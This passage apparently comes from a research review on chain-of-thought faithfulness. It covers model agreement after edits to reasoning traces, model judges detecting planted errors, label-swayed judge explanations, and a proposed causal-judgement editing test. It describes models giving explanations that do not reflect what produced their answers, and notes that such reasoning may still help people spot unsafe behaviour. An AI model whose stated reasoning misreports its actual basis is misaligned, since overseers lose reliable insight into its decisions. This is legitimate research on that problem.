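| Llama-3.2 3B | 28 / 21 / 5 | 13 / 11 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 24 / 14 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 92 / 74 / 68 | 84 / 78 / 65 | 29 / 59 / 21 | 48 / 22 / 16 |
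| Falcon-3 7B | 76 / 72 / 55 | 87 / 83 / 76 | 22 / 46 / 15 | 46 / 34 / 29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63 / 71 / 52 | 72 / 41 / 31 | 28 / 49 / 19 | 55 / 35 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35 / 28 / 27 | 51 / 31 / 26 | 20 / 44 / 17 | 32 / 29 / 22 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 82 / 77 / 67 | 86 / 57 / 46 | 47 / 60 / 34 | 54 / 27 / 22 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85 / 86 / 75 | 85 / 60 / 50 | 57 / 71 / 47 | 66 / 27 / 24 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 / 77 / 64 | 81 / 74 / 59 | 47 / 64 / 35 | 60 / 47 / 43 |
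| Qwen3-235B | 83 / 83 / 70 | 45 / 12 / 10 | 66 / 77 / 56 | 74 / 17 / 16 |
| Average | 63 / 58 / 46 | 70 / 55 / 46 | 29 / 48 / 22 | 46 / 30 / 23 |

The average gap between the two measures is 18 points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC, 7 on TabFact and 24 on CRUXEval. But some gap would appear even if editing made no difference. If a model made independent errors in 20% of its answers, its answers would match its structure 80% of the time before the edit and 80% of the time after it, but both times in only 64% of cases.

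Comparing agreement before and after the edit avoids this problem. On RiceChem, average agreement falls by only about five or six points, and on TabFact it rises by 19 points. TabFact has only two possible answers, so an initial agreement of 29% probably means that many of the models' queries didn't work.

The clearest evidence that models bypass the structure is that the largest Qwen model's agreement on CRUXEval falls from 74% to 17% when the researchers alter its trace. The model can work out the answer from the program without the trace. But 8 is also the correct output of the program in the example above, and the standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone may have altered the trace.

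Somov and colleagues therefore tried prompts that told models to follow the structure if it contradicted the question. On AVeriTeC, the strongest version raised Qwen-3 32B's agreement after edits from 60% to 84%, but Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 12% to 1%. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B's agreement stayed at about 15%. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one.

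In another experiment, the model passed its structure to a tool that calculated the answer, and the gap between the two measures fell below three points in most cases. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that models often failed because they couldn't apply the rule reliably. But the tool also prevents the model from answering directly from the question, so either change could explain the smaller gap.

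Training on examples that followed the edits helped more than prompting on some tasks. On RiceChem, it raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. A model can therefore become more accurate without relying more on the structure it writes.

All 12 are open models that were already dated by late 2026, and the researchers turned off Qwen-3's built-in reasoning. The same method can be used on current reasoning models, but the percentages would have to be measured again.

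### Can models judge the reasoning they read?

Editing tests require many extra answers, so it would be easier if another model could judge faithfulness by reading the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models as judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. The study replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical one.

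In the first task, the judge saw the solution up to a certain step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the full solution and had to find the bad step. Both tasks also included the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Rejects a planted bad step | Rejects the original step | Finds the exact bad step in a full solution | Reports an error in an original solution |
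|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

False alarms make these judges hard to use on full solutions. When a solution contained a planted error, o4-mini reported a problem 94.2% of the time, though not always at the right step. But if one solution in ten contained such an error, only about a fifth of o4-mini's reports would be about solutions that had one.

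The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. After the largest deletions, the judges' average ratings ranged from 2.91 to 3.29. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.17 when it could also see the full original and the deleted steps. This reference rating comes from a model, so it is less certain than the positions of the planted errors.

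Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a judge can recognise faithful reasoning. The planted errors make reasoning unsound, and the deletions make it incomplete. But a sound and complete explanation can still be unfaithful, as with the model that always blames the last person in a story.

The judges' explanations may be unfaithful too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had model judges compare two summaries, then changed only the labels indicating whether a language model had written them. Both the verdicts and the reasons shifted towards the labels. Having the judge record its evidence before choosing made it less sensitive to the labels.

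### An editing test for the short-circuit story

The story of the red and black wires would suit an editing test for actual causation. The question would be whether the black wire caused the short circuit, and the expected answer is no.

The model would first list the factors for each wire and then give its verdict. In a correct list, both wires are necessary, neither is sufficient, and only the red one violates a norm. If the model answers no, the researcher moves the norm violation to the black wire, leaves the rest of the list unchanged, and has the model answer again. If the norm violation in the list decides the verdict, the answer should change to yes.

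The model must give the verdict itself, whereas AC-Reason leaves it to a program. The edit would fit easily into the setting in which Zhang and colleagues had models mark the factors and then answer by themselves. Unlike their factor-effect analysis, it would directly test the model's use of the factors.

| Response to the edited list | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Changes to yes and cites the norm violation | The entry affects the verdict, and the explanation reports this |
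| Changes to yes but gives only another reason | The entry affects the verdict, but the explanation leaves it out |
| Stays with no and corrects the list | The model checked the list against the story, which says little about what produced its first verdict |
| Stays with no and doesn't mention the conflict | The edited entry wasn't enough to change the verdict. The model may have taken the norm from the story or used a shortcut |

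If the model answered yes from the start, it may have relied on necessity alone. The researcher could then change the necessity entry for the black wire instead.

Changing the story would help to interpret an unexplained "no". Suppose we edit the story so that the red wire belongs on the battery and the black one doesn't. If the verdict changes with the story but not with the edited list, the model probably takes the norm from the story and doesn't use the list. If neither edit changes the verdict, the norm probably has little effect on it.

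Another version would delete the sentence about where the wires belong, so that the list no longer contradicts the story. The edit would be less odd, and the model would have nothing to correct. But the deletion also removes a backup source of the verdict, much as keeping Billy from throwing removes the backup to Suzy's rock. A changed verdict would therefore show that the list can determine the answer when it is the only source, but not that it did so when the model had the full story.

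The test also needs controls. One is to add an irrelevant detail to the list, such as the black wire's length, which shouldn't change the verdict. Another is to ask about the red wire, for which moving the norm violation should change the answer from yes to no. A model that is simply more likely to say yes after any edit would fail the second control.

A harder version would use a machine that short-circuits if either wire touches the battery. Icard and colleagues found that people see an abnormal event as less of a cause in such cases, so moving the norm violation to the black wire should make the model less likely to answer yes. A model that has only learned to blame whatever breaks a norm would instead become more likely to answer yes. Measuring the probability of yes would reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

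A search in December 2026 found no study that edits a model's list of causal factors and checks whether its verdict changes. The closest match is Parcalabescu and Frank's set of tests, which edits free-form reasoning on causal judgement questions. Von Recum and colleagues include causal judgement among their logic problems, but combine its results with those for four other tasks.

### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

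A chain of thought that fails these tests may still help people predict what a model will do. *Lie to Me* cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can help people spot unsafe behaviour even if they don't fully match the model's internal computation. If a model mentions only some of the hints it uses, readers still learn about those hints.

The same could be true of causal verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that intentions don't matter to whether Benni caused the damage to the plants. Even if its answer was already fixed as yes when it wrote this, the statement might help readers predict its verdicts on other innocent mistakes. To check this, researchers could have one group of people predict the model's answers to new stories after reading such statements, have another group do so after seeing only the earlier verdicts, and compare the two groups' accuracy.
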